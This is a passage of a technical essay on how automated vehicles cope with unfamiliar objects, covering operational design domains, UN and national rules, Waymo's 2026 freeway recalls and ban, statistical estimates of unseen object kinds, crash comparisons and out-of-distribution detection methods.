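DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, bases its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) on SAE J3016. The definition covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway features". Only that last phrase could exclude a kind of object, for example if an engineer used it to write that the ODD contains no horses.

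ISO 34503, an international standard, gives engineers a more detailed vocabulary. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) describes its three groups of elements: stationary ones such as road types and permanent signs, transient ones such as weather and lighting, and moving ones such as pedestrians. An industry guide from the AVSC, an automated vehicle safety consortium, sorts its vocabulary under seven headings, two of which, "Road Users" and "Non-Static Roadside Objects", are about objects.

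A company has much less control over the moving elements of an ODD than over the rest. If the ODD sets a top speed of 60 km/h, the company can program the car to stay within it. A "no horses" condition is a prediction about what other people and animals will do, so it is still a coverage claim, but for a smaller area.

The car would also struggle to act on such a limit. Suppose the ODD allows only vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and dogs. If a horse walks into the road, the car is outside its ODD and ought to respond. But it must first recognise that the horse is none of the four permitted types, a task the limit was meant to remove. Even someone who knew all the facts couldn't say whether a car that met the street trader's food cart was still inside its ODD.

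Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, observe that these descriptions depend on people's understanding of how conditions vary. Engineers then use the descriptions to decide which data to collect and which tests to run, so an object that nobody thought of will be missing from the ODD, the training data and the tests.

### Fifty factors and their combinations

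Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, tried to list what engineers need to consider when validating an automated vehicle. They thought the usual descriptions of an operational design domain (ODD) were too simple. NHTSA's 2017 guidance named types of road, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints", and in their experience the "other" constraints made a long list.

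Their own list has 50 entries, with eight on the ODD itself, ten on objects, seven on events, four on the car's manoeuvres, and 21 on faults and limitations. A single entry can cover many different things. The one for "other road users" includes street dining, funeral processions, farm equipment, draft animals and endangered species, and the next includes spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft.

Koopman and Fratrik treat the list as four axes, with objects and events sharing one, because a car can meet any combination of entries from different axes. Taking one entry from each gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21, or 11,424 combinations. This is only a rough guide, since some entries overlap and most stand for many different things. The company has to either exclude each combination from the car's intended operation or make sure the car can handle it. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations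 as unlikely, because unlikely things happen quite often to some car in a large fleet.

Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete". A June 2019 blog excerpt of its object entries ends with the question "Is there anything we missed?"

They also think limits help, because a vehicle with a narrow ODD won't have to deal with every entry. A robotaxi confined to central Phoenix can probably cross off landslides and most farm equipment, but not children, wind-blown objects, construction crews or people who have been drinking. It will also see more street dining, motorcades and delivery robots than a car on a country road, so moving the boundary can add objects to the list as well as remove them.

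### What the rules require

Regulators have mostly avoided listing objects. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted for the first global requirements for automated driving systems. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical texts, one under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals, and the other under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but has no such provision.

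Strictly, the first of these has not yet been adopted. United Nations (2026), a notice dated 30 July, still describes it as draft Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

The rules rely more on evidence from the manufacturer than on fixed tests. According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, manufacturers must describe the ODD, including other road users and surrounding traffic. The performance requirements are qualitative, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities, which makes sense if nobody expects the original description to be complete.

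Even so, the drafters had to decide what a "road user" is. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an organisation taking part in the talks, proposed adding animals to the definition. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks these negotiations, reports that some experts then asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts noted that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and they postponed the question to a later meeting.

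Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have "road user" include "sentient entities" such as children and animals, which can't be expected to follow traffic rules. That would cover dogs, but biologists disagree about whether insects are sentient, so whether an insect is a road user would depend on what "sentient" means, which fits Waismann's account of open texture. A companion proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, is more practical and adds animals and children to an openly incomplete list of safety-relevant objects, including those "under the vehicle carriage".

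The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users "in the relevant scenarios", but someone still has to decide which scenarios are relevant. In the United States, NHTSA's guidance is voluntary. The agency is updating it and may include chapters on work zones and remote assistance, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that public comments stay open until July 2027.

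### What a boundary does achieve

Limiting where a car drives reduces its exposure to unfamiliar objects. A car that never leaves Phoenix, for example, has little need to recognise a moose. Limiting its speed may help even more. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 61 metres from 105 km/h, not counting reaction time. At the lower speed, it can stop for almost anything it detects, even if it can't identify the object. At the higher speed, it may have to decide whether to brake while the object is still far away and covered by few lidar points and camera pixels. A low top speed therefore makes gaps in the class list less dangerous, but it doesn't fill them.

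The boundary restricts only the car, though, and other things can cross it. Some city police forces patrol on horseback, so a car whose ODD excludes horses could still meet one. Conditions can also change during a drive, as when fog forms, a burst pipe floods a street, or a crew closes a lane. Koopman and Fratrik's list includes the need to detect and handle excursions beyond the conditions for which engineers validated the car. Even a constantly updated map doesn't remove this problem because, as they point out, some vehicle has to be the first to find a new obstacle.

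### When stopping is dangerous

The fallback is the system's response to a fault or to leaving the ODD. Its aim is a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in the safest place the car can reach. UN documents use "mitigated risk condition" for much the same idea. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials list events that can lead to one, including collisions, faults, ODD exits and an occupant failing to take over when asked.

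Stopping is nearly always a good choice on a quiet street, but in a freeway lane it can be the most dangerous thing the car does. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a lane where traffic moves at 105 km/h. A lorry behind it swerves out at the last moment, and the next driver is 60 metres from the robotaxi. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she covers 44 of those metres before she brakes, and she hits the robotaxi at about 90 km/h. On a street at 40 km/h, she would stop in about 26 metres.

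No single manoeuvre is safe in every situation. After hitting the woman, the Cruise taxi in San Francisco should have stayed still, but it pulled over and badly hurt her. A car with a failing sensor on a freeway, however, should usually get out of the traffic. China's national standard, published in July 2026, reflects this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can hand control back to a person in the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if that person doesn't respond, the system must be capable of changing lanes on the way to a stop. To do that safely, it has to perceive the next lane correctly, possibly just after something has gone wrong with its perception.

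*ADS* (2026), a proposal from SAE, the body behind J3016, noted in April that the draft UN text didn't define an unsafe place to stop or require manufacturers to report when a car had reached its risk condition in one. Regulators could therefore receive no report of a car that stopped in the fast lane, even if they heard about every car that failed to stop. British officials still listed the definition of the risk condition as an open question in September.

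### Waymo's year on the freeways

Freeways seem the easiest roads on which to close the list of objects a vehicle might meet, because American law generally keeps pedestrians and cyclists off them and they have no crossings or parked cars. Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

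In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the Bay Area drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled its fleet in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the recall covered nearly 3,900 vehicles and, citing the recall notice, that the software had repeatedly failed to recognise the closures. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

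On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, which the ban does not cover. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (WFTV, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*).

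Waymo then filed a second freeway recall on 19 November because its cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The Straits Times reports that the company was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.

An ODD that excluded construction zones wouldn't have prevented any of this. A car still has to recognise an excluded condition in order to avoid it, and by Waymo's own account in June, recognition failed. A better class list may not have helped much either. A closed lane has the same surface as an open one, and it is closed because someone decided to close it and marked the closure with cones and signs. The highway patrol vehicles were presumably familiar objects too, but they were driving slowly as an instruction to everyone behind.

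A ban on a whole type of road works much better, because the car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway. Waymo could withdraw from all freeways in a day without knowing exactly what was wrong, whereas it had spent the early summer on a repair that didn't hold. This ability to withdraw quickly is the most useful thing about an ODD. But Waymo learned where the limit should be by first driving beyond it, which is risky when construction crews are on the road. Koopman's complaint in June about Waymo's quick fixes, which already mentioned freeway construction zones, looks stronger after November.

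Narrowing an ODD also has drawbacks. Trips that used the freeway now take surface streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so some of the risk moves there. Koopman told the New York Times that the main commercial loss would be airport rides, according to WFTV. A company with that much to gain from wider limits will keep widening them, and each expansion reopens the question of what its cars might meet. Waymo expanded its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, between the recall and the ban.

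### Can a car tell when it has left its ODD?

If a car could check its surroundings against the written ODD, it could begin its fallback in time. Training a separate detector for every condition in an ODD would take enormous effort, so Ünal and colleagues, several of whom work at Volkswagen, tried vision-language models. These models are trained on images and text together and can search a picture for something from its name or description.

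They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 conditions: 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 traffic signs, 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions" that can disrupt a driving system, such as hard-to-read signs. Each image shows one main condition. The score is recall, the share of images for which the model names that condition.

With a plain list of all 232 names, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.40. Splitting the job among five prompts, each written for an imaginary expert in one group, raised the score to 0.59, and giving each expert criteria to reason through step by step raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to check its own answers gave 0.36, slightly worse than the plain list. The worst method, at 0.22, asked the model what type of road it was looking at and then restricted its choices to conditions that suit such a road. This method applied, on a small scale, the idea behind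 the ODD that knowing where you are tells you what to expect. It failed because a mistake about the road ruled out the right answer. A robotaxi with a good map would rarely mistake the type of road, but its map could be out of date.

Four models then used the best prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and the smaller Molmo 0.45. Ünal and colleagues conclude that 0.73 isn't good enough for a sensor in the car, since a missed condition could let the system run where it shouldn't. The images were also easier than real driving, because the researchers chose ones that showed the condition clearly, mostly in daylight. Newer models would probably do better.

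Ünal and colleagues also point out that a false alarm would trigger a needless fallback, which is itself a hazard in dense traffic. In a second test, on a public collection of street images called Mapillary Vistas, Gemini found 98% of the labelled elements, but 29% of the elements it reported were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of the elements it reported were wrong. Even a far better monitor, one that checked the scene once a second and raised a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, would interrupt the drive about every three hours.

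The study also left out pedestrians, vehicles and animals. Ünal and colleagues argued that specialised detectors already handle moving things well and that still pictures are a poor test of them. The first reason is fair for ordinary cars and people on foot, but much less so for wheelchair users or kangaroos. Because of these omissions, the study doesn't show whether a model could detect that something on the road lies outside the ODD. A monitor with 232 conditions also has a fixed list of its own.

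Ünal and colleagues do recommend using the models offline, for example to check a route against the ODD before cars use it, with people catching the mistakes. A company could find badly marked junctions and faded signs this way, but not lanes closed after the check.

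## How much of the road's variety is still unseen, and can it be measured?

A company can try to estimate how often its cars will meet unfamiliar kinds of objects. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this kind of problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability that the next object is of a kind not yet recorded.

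### Counting the kinds that appear once

Suppose a company has recorded *N* objects and sorted them into kinds, and that *n*₁ of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ *n*₁ / *N*.

The company can't inspect the next object, but it can treat each object already in its record as if it were the next one. It removes each object in turn, leaving the rest in place, and checks whether the remaining *N* − 1 include another of the same kind. There is no other only when the object was the sole example of its kind, which happens in exactly *n*₁ of the *N* checks.

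Each check uses a record that is one object short, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. A kind with probability *p* escapes *N* observations with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the expected missing mass is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*N* over all kinds. The expected value of *n*₁/*N* is the same sum with exponent *N* − 1. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) shows that the difference is at most 1/*N*.

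If 40 kinds appear exactly once in a record of 10 million objects, the estimated missing mass is 40 in 10 million, or 4 in a million. A fleet that meets 50 million objects a day would then meet about 200 a day of kinds absent from the record, with the estimate's bias accounting for at most five. The company can calculate this without knowing how many kinds exist or what the missing ones look like.

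### How wrong can the estimate be?

In 2000 the computer scientists David McAllester and Robert Schapire showed how to limit the error in a Good–Turing estimate. A later theorem by McAllester and Luis Ortiz, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes, leads to a simple version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ *n*₁/*N* + (1 + √2) · √(ln(2/δ) / *N*).

For the company's record and 95% confidence, the added margin is about 1,470 in a million, more than 350 times the estimate itself. The company could guarantee only that its fleet will meet fewer than about 73,500 objects of unseen kinds a day. The margin is so wide because the guarantee holds however the probabilities are spread among the kinds. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of *N*, so at 50 million objects a day, the company would need over 70 years of recording to bring it down to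 4 in a million.

A rougher calculation gives a more useful range. If there are many rare kinds and they turn up independently, the standard error is about √(*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)/*N*, where *n*₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. With *n*₂ = 10, the 95% range is 125 to 275 unseen objects a day. But this formula fails when no kind appears once or twice, because the estimate and its standard error are then both zero.

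No formula can avoid this weakness entirely. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method of estimating the missing mass has a small relative error in all cases, so every method needs some assumption about the probabilities. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) studies long-tailed distributions, in which very many kinds are each rare. For these, the relative error shrinks no faster than *N* to the power −α/2, where α is between 0 and 1 and is larger for heavier tails. The estimate is relatively worse when the tail is light because it depends on kinds that appear once, and a light tail has few of them. A company with a reassuringly small *n*₁ therefore has less reason to trust its estimate than one with a large *n*₁.

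### Eighty missing kinds or 800,000

The missing mass is a probability, so it doesn't reveal how many kinds are missing. The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimator for that in 1984:

missing kinds ≥ *n*₁² / (2*n*₂).

If many kinds of object appear in the record once and few appear twice, most of the rare kinds were nearly missed, so the record has probably missed many others. With 40 kinds seen once (*n*₁ = 40) and 10 seen twice (*n*₂ = 10), the estimate is that at least 80 kinds are missing. This is a minimum because some kinds can be so rare that they hardly affect either count.

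How far the true number of missing kinds exceeds the minimum could matter a great deal to the company. If 80 missing kinds share the 4 in a million equally, the fleet will meet each of them two or three times a day and find nearly all of them within a few days. If 800,000 kinds share it, the fleet will meet each one about once in 11 years. After a year of recording each new kind and fixing the system's handling of it, the fleet would still meet more than 180 unseen objects a day, down from 200. The record of 40 kinds seen once and 10 seen twice fits both possibilities.

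Koopman (2018) makes a similar argument about testing in slides for a NASA workshop. In the example, a company tests a car for a billion miles, and the car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the company sees each about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, it sees only 1% of them. Fixing those reduces the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million miles.

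The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them. It suggests generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situation, which is also the best remedy for a false class assumption.

Koopman chose his two sets of numbers for illustration, and put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one slide. But a company could use Good–Turing to find out which case it is closer to. In either case, it would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost no surprise would be the only one of its kind. If there were 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be 99%.

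Rare events are also hard to learn from once they have been recorded, a problem that Liu and Feng (2022) describe in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Neural networks learn by making small corrections, each averaged over a batch of examples. If only one example in a million is informative about a dangerous event, the useful signal is tiny and the rest of the batch adds noise. Under a simplifying assumption, they prove that the variance of the correction is at least a million times larger than it would be if the network trained only on the informative examples. They add that most research on unbalanced image data deals with ratios of about 100 to 1.

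The first proposed remedy is to train only on the rare events, but someone has to identify them beforehand. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even for a crash, only the last few seconds may be useful.

### What counts as one kind?

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the company divides objects into kinds. Suppose 25 of the 40 kinds seen once are animals, such as an emu, a goat and a tortoise. If the company counts "animal" as a single kind, those 25 no longer count toward *n*₁, which falls to 15. Although nothing on the road has changed, the number of objects of unseen kinds the fleet expects to meet drops from 200 a day to 75.

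The estimated missing mass can take almost any value between 0 and 1, depending on how finely objects are divided into kinds. If the only kind is "object", no new kind can turn up, so the estimate is 0. If every dent and scratch makes a car a new kind, each kind appears only once, so the estimate is 1. Both estimates are correct for the categories chosen, but neither helps an engineer.

A sensible rule would be to put two objects in the same kind if the car can safely make the same assumptions about both. By this rule kangaroos and moose are different kinds, because only kangaroos hop. But an engineer who had worked only with moose, reindeer and cows would have had no reason to classify animals by whether they hop. The engineer would have recorded a kangaroo as the same kind as the other animals, and *n*₁ would have stayed the same.

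Waismann's open texture makes the count uncertain even after the company has chosen its rule. If the record contains one street trader's food cart, *n*₁ depends on whether the cart is a vehicle. That decision changes the estimate by only five objects a day. But people learned words like "vehicle" from common objects, so the doubtful cases are probably concentrated among rare ones, the only ones *n*₁ counts. If half of the 40 objects in *n*₁ were arguable, the fleet's estimate could be anywhere from 100 to 200 a day. More recording would not narrow that range, because the meanings of the words would still be unsettled.

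The count also requires a person or system that can tell when an object is new. A detector with a fixed class list either forces each new object into an old class or misses it, so *n*₁ will be close to zero. In nuScenes, even wheelchair users have hundreds of boxes, so a count by class would find almost no class with just one box. The estimated missing mass would be near zero even though the list has no class for trams.

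### The next object may not resemble the last

Good–Turing estimation assumes that observations are independent and that the next object comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Neither assumption quite holds on the road.

If the company counts boxes, as nuScenes does, one object in view for twenty seconds produces dozens of them, so a kind the company has met only once doesn't count towards *n*₁. Counting encounters instead solves most of this, but a fleet may still count the same food cart every day it passes the same corner. *Just Wing It* (2024) offers a more general correction for sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. For each observation, the method checks whether the same kind appears elsewhere in the record, leaving out the observation's neighbours in time.

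Unseen variety is harder to estimate for a new city, because an estimate made in Phoenix applies only to Phoenix. London adds double-decker buses, milk floats and mounted soldiers. A company has good reason to drive in a new city with trained staff and make a fresh estimate there before removing the driver.

No comparable estimate is possible for objects that don't exist yet. A perfect record of Santa Monica's streets from the month before Bird's launch would have contained no rental e-scooters, and a Good–Turing estimate based on it might have been accurate for that month. The method estimates how much a record missed at the time and place it was made, so a company has to keep repeating the estimate and give older recordings less weight.

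### Have the engineers tested every scenario?

Testers face the same question about scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic such as a car cutting in. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer and colleagues treated it as a version of the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many random coupons someone must collect to get a full set. For 100 equally likely coupons, the average is about 519. If one coupon is much rarer than the rest, the total depends mostly on how long that coupon takes to appear. Similarly, a scenario that occurs once in a million recordings takes a million recordings on average to appear.

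The coupon collector's problem gives testers a more principled reason to stop than running out of money. But it assumes that the collector knows how many coupons there are, or at least how rare the rarest one is, which is much the same as knowing what is still unseen.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes how to sort driving recordings into scenarios. Engineers define features of a scene in formal logic and arrange them in a tree, and a program assigns each recorded stretch of driving to a branch. Coverage is the share of branches that have recordings. An empty branch reveals a gap in the recordings that nobody had noticed, but 100% coverage means only that the recordings fill every branch the engineers thought of.

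The car industry standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even when every part works as intended, such as a camera misreading a shadow. It sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers redesign the system to handle known hazards, and look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road testing. Once they find one, it joins the known group, as the pickup towed at an angle did for Waymo. The company then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

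In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry standards for concentrating on hazards that engineers have already identified, and argue that driving without a human in an open world requires more. To its credit, ISO 21448 puts unknown hazards in a group of their own, but it can't be used to determine how large that group is. Good–Turing estimation could help with that, but it would count harmless and dangerous unknown scenarios together.

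Most unseen objects are probably harmless, and the fleet's 200 a day might be mainly oddly shaped bins on the pavement. If one in a hundred of them is in a car's path, and the car mishandles one in fifty of those, the fleet will make a mistake about every 25 days. A kind of object that one car in the fleet meets once a year adds almost nothing to the missing mass, but it matters a great deal if the car hits a person every time. A company therefore has to estimate harm by counting the encounters that went wrong rather than the objects that looked new.

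### How many miles without a death?

Serious harm is rare, so a company may have no cases to count. The rule of three then gives an upper bound. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The chance that an event with probability *p* does not happen in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0.

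Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and showing that the cars were 20% better than people would take billions of miles.

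The argument still holds for deaths. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no reports of fatal crashes for driverless test cars and robotaxis in the United States from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove almost 50 million driverless miles in that period. By the rule of three, this shows only that Waymo's rate was below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the rate for human drivers.

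The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for also have to come from one system. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but the company changed the software many times over that distance, and one of those releases introduced its school bus fault. Adding up the miles assumes that the newest version is at least as safe as the old ones.

### What the crash records show

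Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they allow comparisons sooner. Another advantage of crash counts over missing mass is that nobody has to decide what kind of object the car hit. If an unfamiliar object leads to an injury, the injury counts whether or not the object had a class.

Waymo compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas with police records for human drivers on the same kinds of road, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). The table gives the injury crashes by type, regardless of fault.

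| Type of crash with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The overall reduction has hardly changed as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Waymo researchers that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles.

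Waymo chose the method for its own comparison, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. It raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Waymo made no such allowance for serious injuries, which probably understates the human rate for those crashes slightly.

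The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh and colleagues collected 977 incidents involving automated cars from federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They excluded incidents that weren't crashes, weren't on a public road or happened while a person was driving, and two with incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company name. They concluded that only 22% would have been reported, and some of these cases were doubtful.

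Collision Repair Mag reports that 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars met the criteria for comparison with 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This difference probably explains much of the weak result for rear-end crashes in Waymo's own figures, since a car can do little about the driver behind it.

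Collision Repair Mag reports that the IIHS result varies by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below it in Los Angeles and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would be expected to have roughly two crashes over that distance, at their overall rate of about four per million miles.

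The study is a preprint, and it acknowledges that deciding what is "reportable" involves judgement. It describes reading every report as unsustainable as fleets grow, and it could compare only Waymo with human drivers because other companies publish little or no mileage. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

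Critics question whether average human driving is the right standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls that bar "way too low" in its headline. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related objection, that comparing new cars full of sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

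An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo weakens the point about old cars. As summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it covers 25.3 million miles and compares Waymo with the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, as well as with all cars. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newest cars, almost as large a difference as against all cars. The study doesn't resolve the point about distracted drivers. Waymo says it would like to compare crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

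Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that driverless cars were significantly less safe than human drivers. That is no longer true of Waymo on city streets, on any of these measures, but both comparisons leave out freeways. AutoSpies reports that Waymo's recall filing lists eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision, so none would have added to Waymo's crash rate even if the comparisons had included freeways. But if the eleven incidents are independent and equally dangerous, their record is still consistent with a chance of up to 24% that the next one causes a collision, which is high when road workers are in the lane.

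Infobae also reports Koopman's view that dashboards of overall safety can serve as public relations and play down rare situations. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* he argues that lower net harm is only a starting point. Koopman and Widen also want companies to avoid negligent driving and shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo bases its judgement of "safe enough" on a separate safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable, and doesn't claim that its crash figures settle the matter.

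A shift in risk from one kind of road user to another is hard to detect in total injury counts. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians injured by human drivers. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would then have injured about one wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars had injured none, the rule of three would show only that they were less than about three times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers. For a kind of road user a hundred times rarer, the upper limit would be about 300 times.

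## How can a car notice and handle an object it cannot name?

A company can learn almost nothing from its crash record about objects its cars rarely meet, so the software has to handle each one when it appears. It must detect that something unfamiliar is ahead, and the car must then respond safely without knowing what it is. Researchers call these out-of-distribution objects.

### How a classifier can be 96% confident and wrong

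A neural network that classifies objects first computes a number for each class, called a logit, which is higher the better the object matches the class. A formula called softmax then turns the logits *z*₁, ..., *z*ₖ into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + ... + exp(*z*ₖ)).

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the listed classes share the full probability even when the object fits none of them. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between the logits. Suppose a car gets logits of 10 for "car", 6 for "pedestrian" and 6 for "cyclist". Softmax gives "car" a probability of 96%. An armchair lying in the road might get −8, −12 and −12. It matches every class badly, but the gaps are the same, so "car" gets 96% again. The 96% means only that the object is almost certainly a car if it is one of the three. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because every training example belongs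 to one of the classes.

Such mistakes happen. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, recorded a chair standing on a road, and their network labelled it "other vehicle" with high confidence. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show an armchair that a network classified as part of the road. The second mistake is worse, because a car avoids vehicles but drives on roads.

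### Scores and distances

The simplest check is to flag an object whenever its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. This catches objects that look a little like several classes, but not the armchair. The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the gaps:

*E* = −log(exp(*z*₁) + ... + exp(*z*ₖ)).

The car's energy is about −10 and the armchair's is about 8, so a threshold of zero separates them easily. The highest logit, 10 for the car and −8 for the armchair, separates them in much the same way.

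Real networks don't always give unfamiliar objects such low logits. In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) compared these scores on nuScenes, treating nine of its rarer classes, including animals, debris, ambulances and wheelchair users, as unknown and training only on scenes without them. The table shows the share of unknown objects that were accepted as known when the threshold accepted 95% of known objects. Its two columns are for two versions of one lidar detector, the first dividing space into small boxes and the second into tall pillars.

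| Method | Boxes | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Highest logit | 55.9% | 66.9% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Training on resized known objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% |

Energy, the better score for the armchair, did far worse here than the plain probability.

ALOOD measures distance to the known classes. A network represents each object as a long list of numbers, and similar objects have similar lists, so software can flag any object whose list is far from every known class. Kösel and colleagues mark the position of each class with a sentence such as "This object is a car", converted into numbers by CLIP, a model that places matching pictures and captions close together. They then train a small extra layer to put each lidar object near the sentence for its class. The method needs no examples of unknown objects and works about equally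 well with both detectors, but it still mistakes more than a third of unknown objects for known ones. It also scores only objects that the detector has already put a box around, so it cannot flag anything the detector misses.

### How much space should "car" cover?

Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They picture each object as a point in a space whose dimensions are its measured features. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where a classifier recognises the point *x* as a member of the class, and 0 elsewhere. Let *O* be the open space, meaning the region far from any training example, and let *S* be a large ball that contains both *O* and the class's training examples. The open space risk is

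*R*(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*,

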